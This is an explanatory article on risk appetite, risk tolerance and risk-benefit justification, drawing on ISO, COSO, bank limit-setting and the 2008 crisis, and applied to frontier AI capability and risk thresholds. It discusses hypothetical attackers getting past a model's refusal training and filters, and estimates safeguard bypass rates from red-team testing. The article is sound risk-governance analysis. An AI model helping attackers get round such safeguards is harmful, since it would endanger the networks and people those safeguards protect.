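# Risk appetite and risk-benefit justification, and their use for frontier AI

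## What risk appetite and risk-benefit justification mean

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain to reach its objectives. A risk-benefit justification is an argument that a risk is acceptable because of the benefits that come with it. Both ideas belong to risk management and assume that nobody can run a bank, a hospital or a chemical plant at zero risk. The people in charge decide how much risk they will carry for a given reward, reduce what they can and accept the rest. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same kind of choice each time they consider releasing a new one.

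Suppose a developer has trained a model that is far better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. Customers would use it to repair hospital networks and payment systems, and the developer expects large benefits for them and for itself. But its testers have found that the model can also help criminals break into those networks. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for such help and added a filter that catches most of the requests the model fails to refuse, but skilled testers still occasionally get past both. What would justify releasing the model?

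The answer depends partly on facts about how often the safeguards fail, how many people will try to defeat them, and what an intruder could do next. It also depends on what counts as an acceptable risk, and the bodies that write the main standards do not agree even on what "risk" means.

### Two meanings of risk

The broader meaning comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. ISO 31000, its general guidance on managing risk (also published in a British edition as BSI's *Risk management*, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so a chance that the new model sells twice as well as planned is a risk, as is a chance that it does not sell at all. ISO's companion vocabulary, ISO 31073 (adopted word for word in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management*,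 2022), has the same definition and notes that taking an opportunity and passing it up are both sources of risk. On this view, the developer still faces risk if it keeps the model in the laboratory.

Safety engineers define risk more narrowly, counting only possible harms, not benefits. Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. The probability has three parts. For the software model, these would roughly be the number of networks within an attacker's reach (exposure), the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards and obtains a working method of intrusion (the hazardous event), and the chance that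 defenders notice in time to prevent or limit the damage. The guide also requires drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A developer whose own testers have broken the filter could hardly claim that criminals' attempts to break it were unforeseeable.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so it does not require zero risk. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Benefits help determine the tolerable level, since the grounds the guide lists for setting it include the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, a product's suitability for its purpose, and cost effectiveness.

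ISO 31000 treats benefits as part of risk, whereas Guide 51 keeps them separate, to be weighed against the harm afterwards. To weigh benefits against harm, a risk-benefit justification needs the Guide 51 definition. If a developer's figure for "risk" already includes benefits, the expected gains may have offset the harm before anyone has looked at the harm alone, and a reader who then adds the benefits will count them twice.

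### Appetite, capacity, tolerance and the rest

The definition of risk appetite that opens this section is close to the one in ISO 31073, which defines it as the "amount and type" of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain, but leaves out the objectives. In ISO 31000, ISO expresses the same idea without the word "appetite" by asking organisations to specify the amount and type of risk they may or may not take, relative to objectives.

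The other influential definition comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. It defines risk appetite as the amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an entity will accept in pursuit of value (quoted in Rittenberg and Martens, 2012, *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*). COSO has since added "types" of risk to the definition, according to *Establishing Your Company's Risk Appetite*, an accounting firm's summary of the newer guidance. In COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), risk appetite is part of choosing a strategy, and the board reviews and challenges management's proposals.

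The Project Management Institute's *How much risk is too much risk?* lists eleven terms related to risk appetite and remarks that no one seems able to define how they differ. Three questions on the same page are more helpful: how much risk can we take, how much do we want to take, and how much should we take? Risk capacity answers the first and risk appetite the second. A risk-benefit justification tries to answer the third, which neither capacity nor appetite settles.

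Risk capacity is the largest loss an organisation could suffer and still continue. ISO 31073 does not define it, although ISO 31000 lists an organisation's capacity among the things to consider when setting its risk criteria. Rittenberg and Martens define capacity as the amount of risk an entity can support in pursuit of its objectives, and give an example of a company that took on as much risk as it could bear. A defence contractor that dealt in trucks decided to develop a vehicle for the kinds of war then being fought. If it had failed to win a new government order, it would have gone out of business, but Rittenberg and Martens say that it would almost certainly have failed slowly otherwise. The board agreed with management after a long debate, and investors knew enough about the danger that the share price fell to historic lows.

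The definitions of risk tolerance conflict. ISO 31073 defines it as the readiness of an organisation, or of an interested party outside it, to bear the risk that remains after treatment. COSO defines it as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective. Boultwood (2025), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, uses the word for the maximum risk an organisation will take when it pursues one specific risk. Suppose the developer wants its safeguards to stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. A COSO tolerance might be a band around that target, so that stopping 98 is still acceptable. Boultwood's tolerance would be a ceiling, perhaps a number of successful bypasses per month. ISO's tolerance need not be a number, because it is the readiness of the developer, or of a hospital that could be harmed, to bear the risk from what the safeguards miss. The developer could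 therefore be within its COSO band while the hospital has no tolerance in ISO's sense. For anyone who has to write limits, the most practical meaning is the largest deviation, or the highest level of a particular risk, that an organisation will bear before it must act.

Risk criteria are what an organisation uses to judge whether a risk matters. They can come from its own objectives or from laws and standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an exact criterion from American civil aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

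Inherent risk is the risk without safeguards, which for the software model means without the refusal training and the filter. Residual risk is what remains with both in place. ISO 31073 has no entry for inherent risk. In a note on residual risk, ISO warns that it can include risk nobody has identified, such as a way round the filter that no tester has thought of.

ISO 31073 and Guide 51 define "residual risk" differently. In ISO 31073 it is the risk left after treatment, which includes sharing a risk through contracts or insurance. In Guide 51 it is the risk left after measures that remove hazards or reduce risk. If the developer insures itself against lawsuits, its residual risk falls under ISO 31073 but stays the same under Guide 51, because the hospital is just as likely to lose its network. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer and acceptance from their definition of mitigation because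 neither reduces harm.

### Whose risk the appetite covers

Suppose the developer expects to earn $2 billion from the release, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone uses the model in an attack that does $500 billion of damage to other people. The developer can lose at most its $20 billion in assets. If it counts only the effect on its own finances, the expected loss is $20 million, or one per cent of the expected earnings, and release looks easy to justify. If it counts the harm to other people, the expected loss is $500 million. Even if the developer paid out everything it owns, $480 million of that expected loss would fall on people who have no claim on the $2 billion. Release might still be justified if the benefits to the public are great enough, but the developer's appetite for commercial risk is not evidence that they are.

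The truck maker's shareholders had heard about the danger of its gamble and could sell their shares, as many evidently did, but a patient in a hospital whose network goes down has had no warning and no way to avoid the risk.

The ISO 31000 definition does not prevent a developer from giving weight to public safety, since objectives may include health and safety. ISO also tells organisations to take their obligations and stakeholders' views into account when they set criteria, and to consider consequences for people outside the organisation. A developer that wrote "no serious harm to the public" into its objectives, and gave it real weight, would end up close to Guide 51. But the organisation chooses both the wording and the weight, and ISO 31073 notes that an opportunity for one party may be a threat to another. Guide 51 starts from society's values, so the developer's own objectives do not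 decide what is tolerable.

Because risk appetite refers to the "amount and type" of risk, it can differ from one type to another. A commentator in Finyear, a financial-technology daily, asks how anyone could combine a tolerance for safety issues with a tolerance for currency exposures, and concludes that each area needs its own level. A company can consistently accept a lot of risk in entering new markets and very little risk of injuries, and its appetite for the first doesn't permit it to take more of the second.

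### The stages of the process

Under ISO 31000, the developer first sets its *criteria*, including how much risk of each type it may take. Next, in *identification*, it finds and describes what could go wrong, including from sources outside its control, such as criminals. In *analysis*, it estimates likelihood and consequences and assesses how well the existing safeguards work. The standard notes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that combining techniques generally gives more insight. In *evaluation*, the developer compares the results with its criteria. It may then do nothing further, study the risk more, keep its existing controls, consider options for treatment, or reconsider its objectives. *Treatment* means avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting the risk. The developer then decides whether the remaining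 risk is acceptable and, if not, treats it again.

Appetite therefore comes at the start, as a general statement, and a risk-benefit justification comes near the end, as an argument about one case. A risk may fall well within appetite and still not be worth taking because it brings no benefit, while a release with enormous benefits may exceed any limit the developer has set. In the second case, the sequence alone does not stop the developer from raising the limit, because ISO treats criteria as open to continual review and amendment. As a check, ISO asks the organisation to record the outcome of the evaluation, communicate it, and have it validated at an appropriate level.

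### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a system learns patterns from large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. This makes even the first stage difficult, because the developer can list only some of the uses people will find, whereas the maker of a heart monitor can write down what it is for. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. These policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. For the model in the example, a threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help.

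A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold, which sets a probability and severity of harm that the developer must not exceed, like the aviation figure. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability as a proxy for risk, but object that it often omits context, such as who is likely to attack and with what means. Safeguards are then harder to justify or calibrate because they aren't tied to a concrete accident. The proxy is still practical, because testers can measure what a model can do before its release, whereas a new model has no record of accidents from which to calculate a rate.

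Many developers also reason in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what is already present. Absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's. If each developer measures its new model against a rival's latest, every release can look like a small addition while the total keeps rising.

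## How an organisation sets a risk appetite and turns it into limits

If a board declares only "a low appetite for trading losses", traders cannot tell how many bonds they may buy, and nobody can show that a trader has bought too many. Organisations therefore turn this appetite into limits in stages. They work out how much they could lose, write down how much they are willing to lose, divide that amount into limits, set warning levels below the limits, and decide in advance who has to act when someone crosses one.

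Much of the guidance on these stages comes from finance, where managers can express most risks in money. The main international text is *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 countries, wrote it chiefly for institutions whose failure would endanger others.

### From strategy to a written statement

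A bank starts with its strategy, because lending to house-buyers carries different risks from trading bonds. It then works out its risk capacity, which the Financial Stability Board defines as the most risk a bank can take on with its present resources before it breaks the constraints on it. Those constraints include the capital and cash that regulators require, the bank's duties to depositors and other customers, and the limits of its own systems and expertise. Risk capacity is a stricter limit than the largest loss the bank could survive, since a bank can fall below its required capital while it still owns more than it owes. Because expertise is also a constraint, a bank with ample capital but nobody who understands a complicated security has little capacity to hold it.

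An organisation's risk appetite must not exceed its risk capacity. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help to draw up a written statement of risk appetite, which the board of directors approves, though at some banks the board only "receives" or "notes" it. The Financial Stability Board observes that boards which approve the statement tend to understand it better. That may be partly because directors who take an interest are the ones who insist on approving it. Supervisors should check the board's minutes for evidence that the directors scrutinised management's proposal before approving it.

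The statement sets a maximum for each important risk and for all of them together, in measures such as lost earnings or capital, and gives the assumptions behind the bank's plans. The bank must be able to use these measures to divide the total among its businesses and later to add up the risk those businesses are actually taking. For risks that are hard to quantify, such as unethical selling, the bank explains in words why it avoids the risk and chooses an indicator managers can use to monitor it. The Financial Stability Board also wants banks to link the statement to pay. Otherwise, a trader whose bonus grows with every position above a limit has little reason to keep to it.

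### A position for each type of risk

A government department cannot put most of its risks into pounds. The British government's handbook on risk management, the *Orange Book* (2013) of the Government Finance Function and HM Treasury, therefore comes with separate advice on appetite, the Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021). The note has a scale of five levels, from "averse" to "eager", with a description of each level for each type of risk. For three types, the descriptions come to this:

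| Level | Legal challenge | New technology | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | Avoid anything open to challenge, even if the challenge would fail | Generally avoid it | No tolerance for loss or damage to property, information or people |
| Minimal | Be very sure of winning | Only what is essential to protect current operations | Stringent measures to minimise loss or damage |
| Cautious | Be reasonably sure of winning | Consider established, mature systems | Accept limited risks that support the work |
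| Open | Likely to win, and the gain outweighs the harm | Consider systems that improve delivery | Let new staff start before vetting is complete |
| Eager | Likely to lose, but the benefits could be exceptional | Treat it as a key to operations | Also permit travel in areas the Foreign Office restricts |

For each main risk, a department picks two points on the scale. The optimal position is the level of risk it aims to operate with, and the tolerable position is the level it is willing to operate with. For legal challenges, for example, its optimal position might be "cautious" and its tolerable position "open". It also has to say whether it means inherent or residual risk. A department that wants to avoid inherent risk would have to refuse almost any decision with an uncertain outcome. If it is averse only to residual risk, it can go ahead once it has assurance that its safeguards reduce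 the risk enough.

In an example from the Government Finance Function, a department's risk appetite is "open" for sharing routine official documents, "minimal" for secret ones, and "averse" for top-secret ones, whose disclosure could lead to many deaths. Similar reasoning explains why an organisation can have a high appetite for innovation risk and almost none for safety risk. When a trial of new office software fails, the organisation loses the money it put in and can stop. It accepts the chance of that loss in return for a possible gain, so a larger appetite may bring a larger reward. Accepting more injuries brings no reward in itself. Many injuries are also permanent, and the people injured often had no part in the decision.

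Risk appetite ratings can conflict when one project carries both risks. The Orange Book's example categories include technology, property and reputation but no separate category for safety. It treats harm to people as a possible consequence of failure in any category. Suppose a hospital is eager about technology and averse to harming patients, and wants to try an unproven system for setting drug doses. Its technology rating would allow the trial, but its safety rating would not. The Government Finance Function tells organisations to record how they balanced such conflicts, but does not require them to follow the stricter rating. Unless the hospital's board has ruled out the trade-off beforehand, repeated exceptions for new technology can gradually weaken the limit on harm to patients, even if each exception is well documented. The hospital could keep to both ratings by first running the system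 on old records, where a wrong dose would harm nobody.

### From a maximum loss to one desk's limit

Take an imaginary bank with £10 billion of capital, of which regulators require it to keep at least £7 billion. It can lose £3 billion before it breaks that rule. Its board decides that it should lose no more than £1.5 billion in a severe recession, which the bank's risk team has described in detail, down to the fall in the price of each kind of asset. The other £1.5 billion is there in case the recession is worse than the team imagined or its estimates are wrong. The bank then divides the board's figure:

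| | Largest loss in the recession scenario (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Lending | 800 |
| Trading | 400 |
| Fraud, system failures and lawsuits | 200 |
| Held back, unallocated | 100 |
| **Whole bank** | **1,500** |

The trading division splits its £400 million limit among four desks: £150 million for government bonds, £100 million for shares, £50 million for currencies and £100 million for corporate bonds. Because the desk limits add up to £400 million, the division would stay within its own limit even if all four desks lost their full amounts at once. The bank could set larger desk limits if it assumed that the desks will rarely all do badly together, but in a crisis they might. The Financial Stability Board tells banks to consider, when setting limits, how losses in different businesses can compound each other.

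The corporate-bond desk needs its limit in terms it can use. In the scenario, corporate bonds lose 10 per cent of their value, so a limit of £100 million allows the desk to hold £1 billion of them. The bank also sets an early-warning trigger at 80 per cent of the limit, a scenario loss of £80 million, which the desk reaches when it holds £800 million of bonds. (An AI developer's capability threshold is a similar kind of trigger.)

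If the desk holds £780 million of bonds and buys another £70 million, its scenario loss rises to £85 million, which is above the trigger but below the limit. The desk has not lost any money, but the bank's rules require its head to tell the chief risk officer the same day, stop buying, and present a plan within two days. The desk could sell £50 million of bonds to get back to the trigger level, buy protection against a fall in their price, or ask permission to stay above the trigger until a fixed date. The bank chose these rules itself, but the Financial Stability Board expects the chief risk officer to act in good time on exposures that are close to a limit, and a trigger sets the level at which an exposure counts as close.

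Before the desk has sold anything, markets become more volatile and the risk team raises the assumed fall in corporate bond prices from 10 to 13 per cent. The scenario loss on £850 million of bonds rises to £110.5 million, which puts the desk over its limit even though it has bought no more bonds. A limit based only on the amount of bonds held would not have shown this increase in the potential loss. The Financial Stability Board asks for limits that use forward-looking assumptions, so that a bank does not unknowingly exceed its risk capacity as markets change.

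The head of the desk must now report the breach promptly to the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer has to judge whether it could push the whole bank past its risk appetite. If it could, the chief executive and the board must also hear of it promptly. This breach could not do so even if every other business had used its full allowance, because trading is only £10.5 million over its share and the bank has £100 million in reserve. The directors will still discuss the breach at their regular review and check that managers dealt with it. If it had been serious, the bank would also have notified its supervisor under the chief executive's notification policy.

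To get back under its limit, the desk would have to sell about £81 million of bonds. It may prefer to ask for a higher limit, which the Financial Stability Board allows as long as the total for the whole institution stays within what the board agreed. To stay within that total, the bank could reduce risk elsewhere or transfer another desk's unused allowance. The Financial Stability Board also suggests increasing the bank's capacity, but this fits less well because new capital lets the bank bear more risk without changing how much its directors have agreed to take. The desk cannot raise its own limit, because the chief risk officer approves limits together with the chief executive and the chief financial officer.

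### Review, and the temptation to move the line

The rules for reviewing a limit matter as much as the number, because a limit does not restrain a bank that raises it after every breach. The Government Finance Function says that organisations should not reset their appetite statements to change how a risk they already tolerate looks. They may reconsider whether the assumptions behind a statement still hold, and may sometimes have to recognise that they need to carry more risk than before, as public bodies had to do quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Function advises organisations to document the decision behind a one-off exception and keep it open to scrutiny. If the new conditions look likely to last, it advises them to restate their positions openly and review them often.

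A department that decides to exceed its risk appetite must record its reasons and get proper authorisation, which may mean a formal instruction from a minister, and it may have to accept extra monitoring. The Government Finance Function says that if a risk has stayed outside the stated appetite and nobody is acting on it or feels any urgency, the organisation should ask whether its real appetite is larger than the one it wrote down.

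Warning indicators can also show that an organisation is spending money to push a risk well below its target level. The organisation can then stop some of the planned improvements and use the money where it would do more good.

### What the inquiries into 2008 found

Large banks had risk limits before the financial crisis of 2008, but some of those limits achieved little, according to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). The group, a forum of bank supervisors from seven countries, interviewed thirteen large firms about their funding in late 2008. It then asked twenty firms to assess their own risk management, and questioned fifteen of them further.

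It concluded that some boards and senior managers had failed to set an acceptable level of risk, measure it and keep to it. In several cases, firms admitted that they had taken different risks from the ones their directors thought they were taking. Few boards were willing to add up the individual limits and state the total as the firm's appetite. Appetite statements often contained no plan for what the firm would do after a breach or a loss of capital. In the bank example, this would mean setting the £100 million limit without planning what to do when the desk crossed it.

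The Senior Supervisors Group also explained why firms found limits hard to enforce. Staff who brought in revenue had more standing than those who controlled risk. Many firms calculated bonus pools as a percentage of net revenue, without deducting many expenses or the cost of the capital at stake. Many firms also lacked computer systems that could add up within hours what they stood to lose if a given trading partner failed, so they could not have compared the total with a limit in time to act.

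These findings don't prove that better appetite statements would have prevented the crisis. The supervisors saw the failure to manage funding as central to it. Firms had used very short-term loans to pay for assets they could not sell quickly. Many firms also told the supervisors that incentives and controls had failed across the industry, both at firms that needed government support and at firms that didn't. Weak governance was therefore too common to explain, on its own, which firms collapsed.

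HBOS, a British bank, shows a more basic failure. On 1 October 2008 it was close to being unable to pay its debts as they fell due, and it asked the Bank of England for emergency funds. *The failure of HBOS plc* (FCA and PRA, 2015) concluded that a lack of cash set off the failure, but that this shortage largely reflected doubts about whether the bank was solvent. An earlier parliamentary inquiry estimated that losses in three divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”*, 2013).

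The board of HBOS never determined its appetite for risk, according to Advance HE, a British higher-education body that summarised the regulators' report. Another summary, the law firm MinterEllison's *Governance lessons from the new report on HBOS's demise*, describes fast-growing divisions that had no process for defining appetite beyond broad limits for each industry. In the international division, people repeatedly pointed out the dangers of rapid growth, but the division generally did little to restrain its plans. The board itself had approved the emphasis on growth. The main problem at HBOS was therefore that the directors had not set clear limits against which such warnings could be judged.

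Yet HBOS had procedures. The parliamentary inquiry called its board a model of "the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted in the law blog Corporate Law and Governance, *UK*, 2013). If that is right, a bank could follow every stage of the procedure and still not control its risks.

### Whether one figure can describe an appetite

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, had already argued that the procedure itself was partly to blame. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) criticised enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks within one framework, which COSO did much to spread. He wrote that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis.

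Power argues that an organisation has no single risk appetite to find, because departments such as sales and audit want different amounts of risk and may not even agree on what counts as a risk. He is objecting to the usual view of an organisation as a thermostat, in which the board sets the level of risk, managers measure it, and somebody corrects any deviation. According to Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a blog review that quotes Power's paper at length, he proposes treating "risk appetizing" as a process in which people with different values and incentives work out what they will accept. The imaginary bank's figure of £1.5 billion would then be one result of that process. It would not settle whether a salesman may sell customers a product they do not understand, although that decision could cost the bank a great deal.

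Power also thinks that staff find detailed controls reassuring, because the controls produce records that auditors can check and that show staff followed the rules. Thinking about how the business could fail in some unfamiliar way is less comfortable, and compliance work leaves little time for it. Each firm can document its own controls and still miss how its losses depend on what happens at other firms. At worst, Power says, the resulting security is illusory. He suggests learning from business continuity management, the planning that keeps an organisation running after a disaster, because it brings together specialists from different fields to work out what would happen.

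Later guidance does more to encourage broad discussion of risk appetite than to limit paperwork. The Government Finance Function recommends a separate position for each main type of risk, so it does not depend on one figure, and discussions with the people affected. The Financial Stability Board asks for involvement from staff at every level and wants directors to use the risk appetite statement to challenge management. But both also ask for a great deal of documentation and auditing. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, has reported Power's criticism of the "empty statements" that some organisations and regulators use.

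Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019) argue in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of ‘Risk Appetite’* that the term itself is confused. An appetite is for something rewarding, and nobody in business wants risk for its own sake. A manager offered the same reward at two levels of risk would choose the lower risk, unless the manager had taken literally an instruction to have a bigger appetite. They add that organisations rarely settle what their limits measure. A limit on "loss" might or might not include damage to reputation, or losses to people other than shareholders.

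Marshall and colleagues also warn that limits can backfire. People who feel protected by a safety measure may take more risk elsewhere, so a manager under a tight limit could look for risks that the limit does not cover. People can also get used to small breaches until nobody takes the limit seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made that kind of drift famous in her 1996 book on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. This argument is theoretical, and Marshall and colleagues still call risk appetite a valuable tool, though one that needs more work before it can change how people behave.

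In *On the Meaning and Use of the Risk Appetite Concept*, the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven (2013) also defends the concept of risk appetite. He acknowledges that some writers think risk management would do better without it, but argues that it has a role if people interpret it suitably. He finds that some definitions of "risk" support the concept well and others do not. Expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, shows why the definition matters. A certain loss of £1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 billion have the same expected loss, so if risk means expected loss, an appetite of "£1 million of risk" would permit both. A board that would accept the first but not the second has to define its appetite differently, which is why the imaginary bank's figure refers to the loss in a severe recession.

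PMI, the project management body, describes risk appetite as an internal tendency to take risk in a given situation. To set a threshold, people must combine it with their attitude towards the particular risk, so appetite is not meant to determine the decision by itself. This answers the complaint that one figure cannot describe how an organisation decides, but it also weakens the claim that a board can control risk by setting its appetite.

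### Whether appetite statements change behaviour

A direct test of whether appetite statements affect risk-taking would compare the risks that similar organisations take with and without one, or before and after they adopt one. Surveys of practice instead cover how firms understand and use their frameworks. Tapestry Networks' *Enabling more effective risk appetite frameworks* reports on discussions among leaders of large banks at a time when many were adopting formal statements for the first time, and found that the purpose of the frameworks remained unclear. Some years later, PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017) reported on a survey of financial firms, which still differed markedly in how they put the parts of a framework to work and how they linked it to other decisions. If firms use their frameworks so differently, knowing that a firm has one is little help in judging how much risk it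 takes.

Firms' reports about themselves may also be unreliable. In the exercise after the 2008 crisis, most firms said they fully or partly complied with most of the risk management recommendations. The Senior Supervisors Group checked their answers and found them too favourable overall. It was also unsure whether the changes firms had made since the crisis, many of them new reporting lines and committee memberships, would improve how the firms were run.

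A bank's decisions are better evidence of whether its risk appetite has any effect. The Financial Stability Board suggests that supervisors ask directors and senior managers how the appetite has affected those decisions. If the limits matter, the bank should be able to name a loan it refused, a position it made a trading desk sell, or a growth plan it cut back because of them.

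## How AI developers and regulators state the limit

The imaginary bank derived its corporate-bond desk's limit from the total its directors were willing to lose in a severe recession. Most AI developers publish capability thresholds, which are equivalent to the desk's limit. But they don't state how much risk they will accept once a model has crossed a threshold and the stronger safeguards are in place, so they have nothing that corresponds to the directors' figure.

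Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability that could lead to severe harm. One is cybersecurity, which has a High level and a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

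A developer that releases such a model still accepts some chance that a criminal will get past the safeguards and shut down a hospital. The definition of the Critical level describes only what the model can do, so it fits whether that chance is one in ten a year or one in a million. The developer has a risk appetite, since it has decided to bear the remaining risk, but outsiders cannot tell how large that appetite is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, supports the general direction of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse but makes a similar complaint about the High level, that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

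### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Most of those that later published frameworks chose capabilities. Governments at the summit also said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk.

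A few weeks later, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argued for setting risk thresholds, the option that companies had neglected. Their example is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They noticed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster, and seldom how likely the disaster was. A company that doesn't consider likelihood may restrict an ability that few people could or would misuse. It may also treat two dangers inconsistently, for example by requiring strict safeguards for a biological ability that would cause one expected death a year, and none for a hacking ability that would cause fifty. The company could not see this mismatch from capability thresholds alone, because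 they don't measure the two abilities in a common unit.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that a company should set its limit before it sees the risk estimate for a new model, because afterwards it has a strong incentive to accept whatever the estimate is. A regulator that sets a risk threshold can leave the choice of safeguards to the company, so the rules do not have to prescribe a technique that may soon be out of date.

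Yet they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of the risk from AI are too unreliable to decide releases by risk thresholds alone. Companies would first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for more outside testing, but it would not automatically have to stop.

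Koessler and colleagues make sensible use of weak risk estimates, but they accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, either because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. Any company that wants to release a model will be able to find reasons for distrust, so someone other than the people launching the product needs to decide whether those reasons are good.

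### Turning a probability of deaths into a safeguard

Suppose the board of the developer with the flaw-finding model adopts this limit: in any year, the chance that the model's help leads to an attack killing 1,000 people or more must not exceed one in 10,000. To turn that into a requirement for the safeguards, the developer needs a risk model, which is an account of the steps that lead from an ability to a harm. A very simple one multiplies three numbers:

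*yearly chance of disaster ≈ number of groups that try × chance that a group gets past the safeguards × chance that a group with the model's full help succeeds*

If ten groups a year seriously tried to use the model for such an attack, and a group with the model's full help would succeed 2 times in 100, the chance of disaster without safeguards would be about 10 × 0.02, or 20 per cent a year. To reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the safeguards would have to let through no more than one group in 2,000, because 10 × 0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.0001.

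The same calculation gives a capability threshold. Without safeguards, all ten groups get the model's full help, so the developer stays within the limit only if that help gives each group a chance of success of one in 100,000 or less. The developer should therefore look for the level of hacking ability at which a group's chance would rise above that figure, and require safeguards from that level up. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds indirectly in this way.

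Most of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Assumed value | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 10 | Intelligence services, in part |
| Chance of success with the model's full help | 2 in 100 | Nobody with precision, since such attacks are so rare |
| Chance of success without the model | Zero | Experts on infrastructure and terrorism, roughly |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | At most 1 in 2,000 (the result) | The developer, through testing |

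The requirement depends heavily on these guesses. If the number of groups and their chance of success are both ten times lower than assumed, it allows the safeguards to let through one group in 20, but if both are ten times higher, it allows only one in 200,000. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack and by what means.

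The third row of the table matters because some groups might succeed without help from AI. If a group already had a 0.5 in 100 chance of success, the model's help would add only 1.5 in 100, and the safeguards could let through one group in 1,500. Koessler and colleagues advise measuring such an increase in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

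Even the input that the developer can test is hard to establish. The developer would need about 6,000 independent teams of testers to try and fail before it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one group in 2,000 can get through. The teams would also have to be as skilled and patient as real attackers. Real attackers are not independent, because one group can publish a method that lets the others in.

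The choice of limit matters even more than the estimates. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators set for accidents killing 1,000 people. British authorities regulating the transport of dangerous substances treated a chance of one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. A Swiss agency treated one in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The British authorities would therefore reject the imaginary board's limit. If the board adopted the Swiss figure, its safeguards could let through only one group in 200 million. These limits cover different activities, so neither transfers directly to a model that people use all over the world, but the board could not decide which to prefer by gathering better evidence about attackers.

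The board also has to decide what the limit covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosions, toxic releases and blast waves from rocket launches. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total about the same. An AI developer that allows a risk of one in 10,000 for hacking and another one in 10,000 for biological weapons accepts a total of about two in 10,000. If five developers do this, the public bears about ten in 10,000, although every company is within its limits.

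### What five developers treat as unacceptable

None of the five best-known American and British developers of frontier AI has specified every part of a limit like the board's. The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The rows below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow that study. Companies often revise these frameworks, so the exact wording may have changed since.

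| Developer | What it treats as the limit | What the limit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Four thresholds, including significant help to people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | Abilities and uses of a model |
| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | High and Critical levels of ability that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Abilities, with a size of harm behind them |
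| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model brings a "heightened risk of severe harm" | Abilities |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Outcomes, with the abilities that could lead to them |
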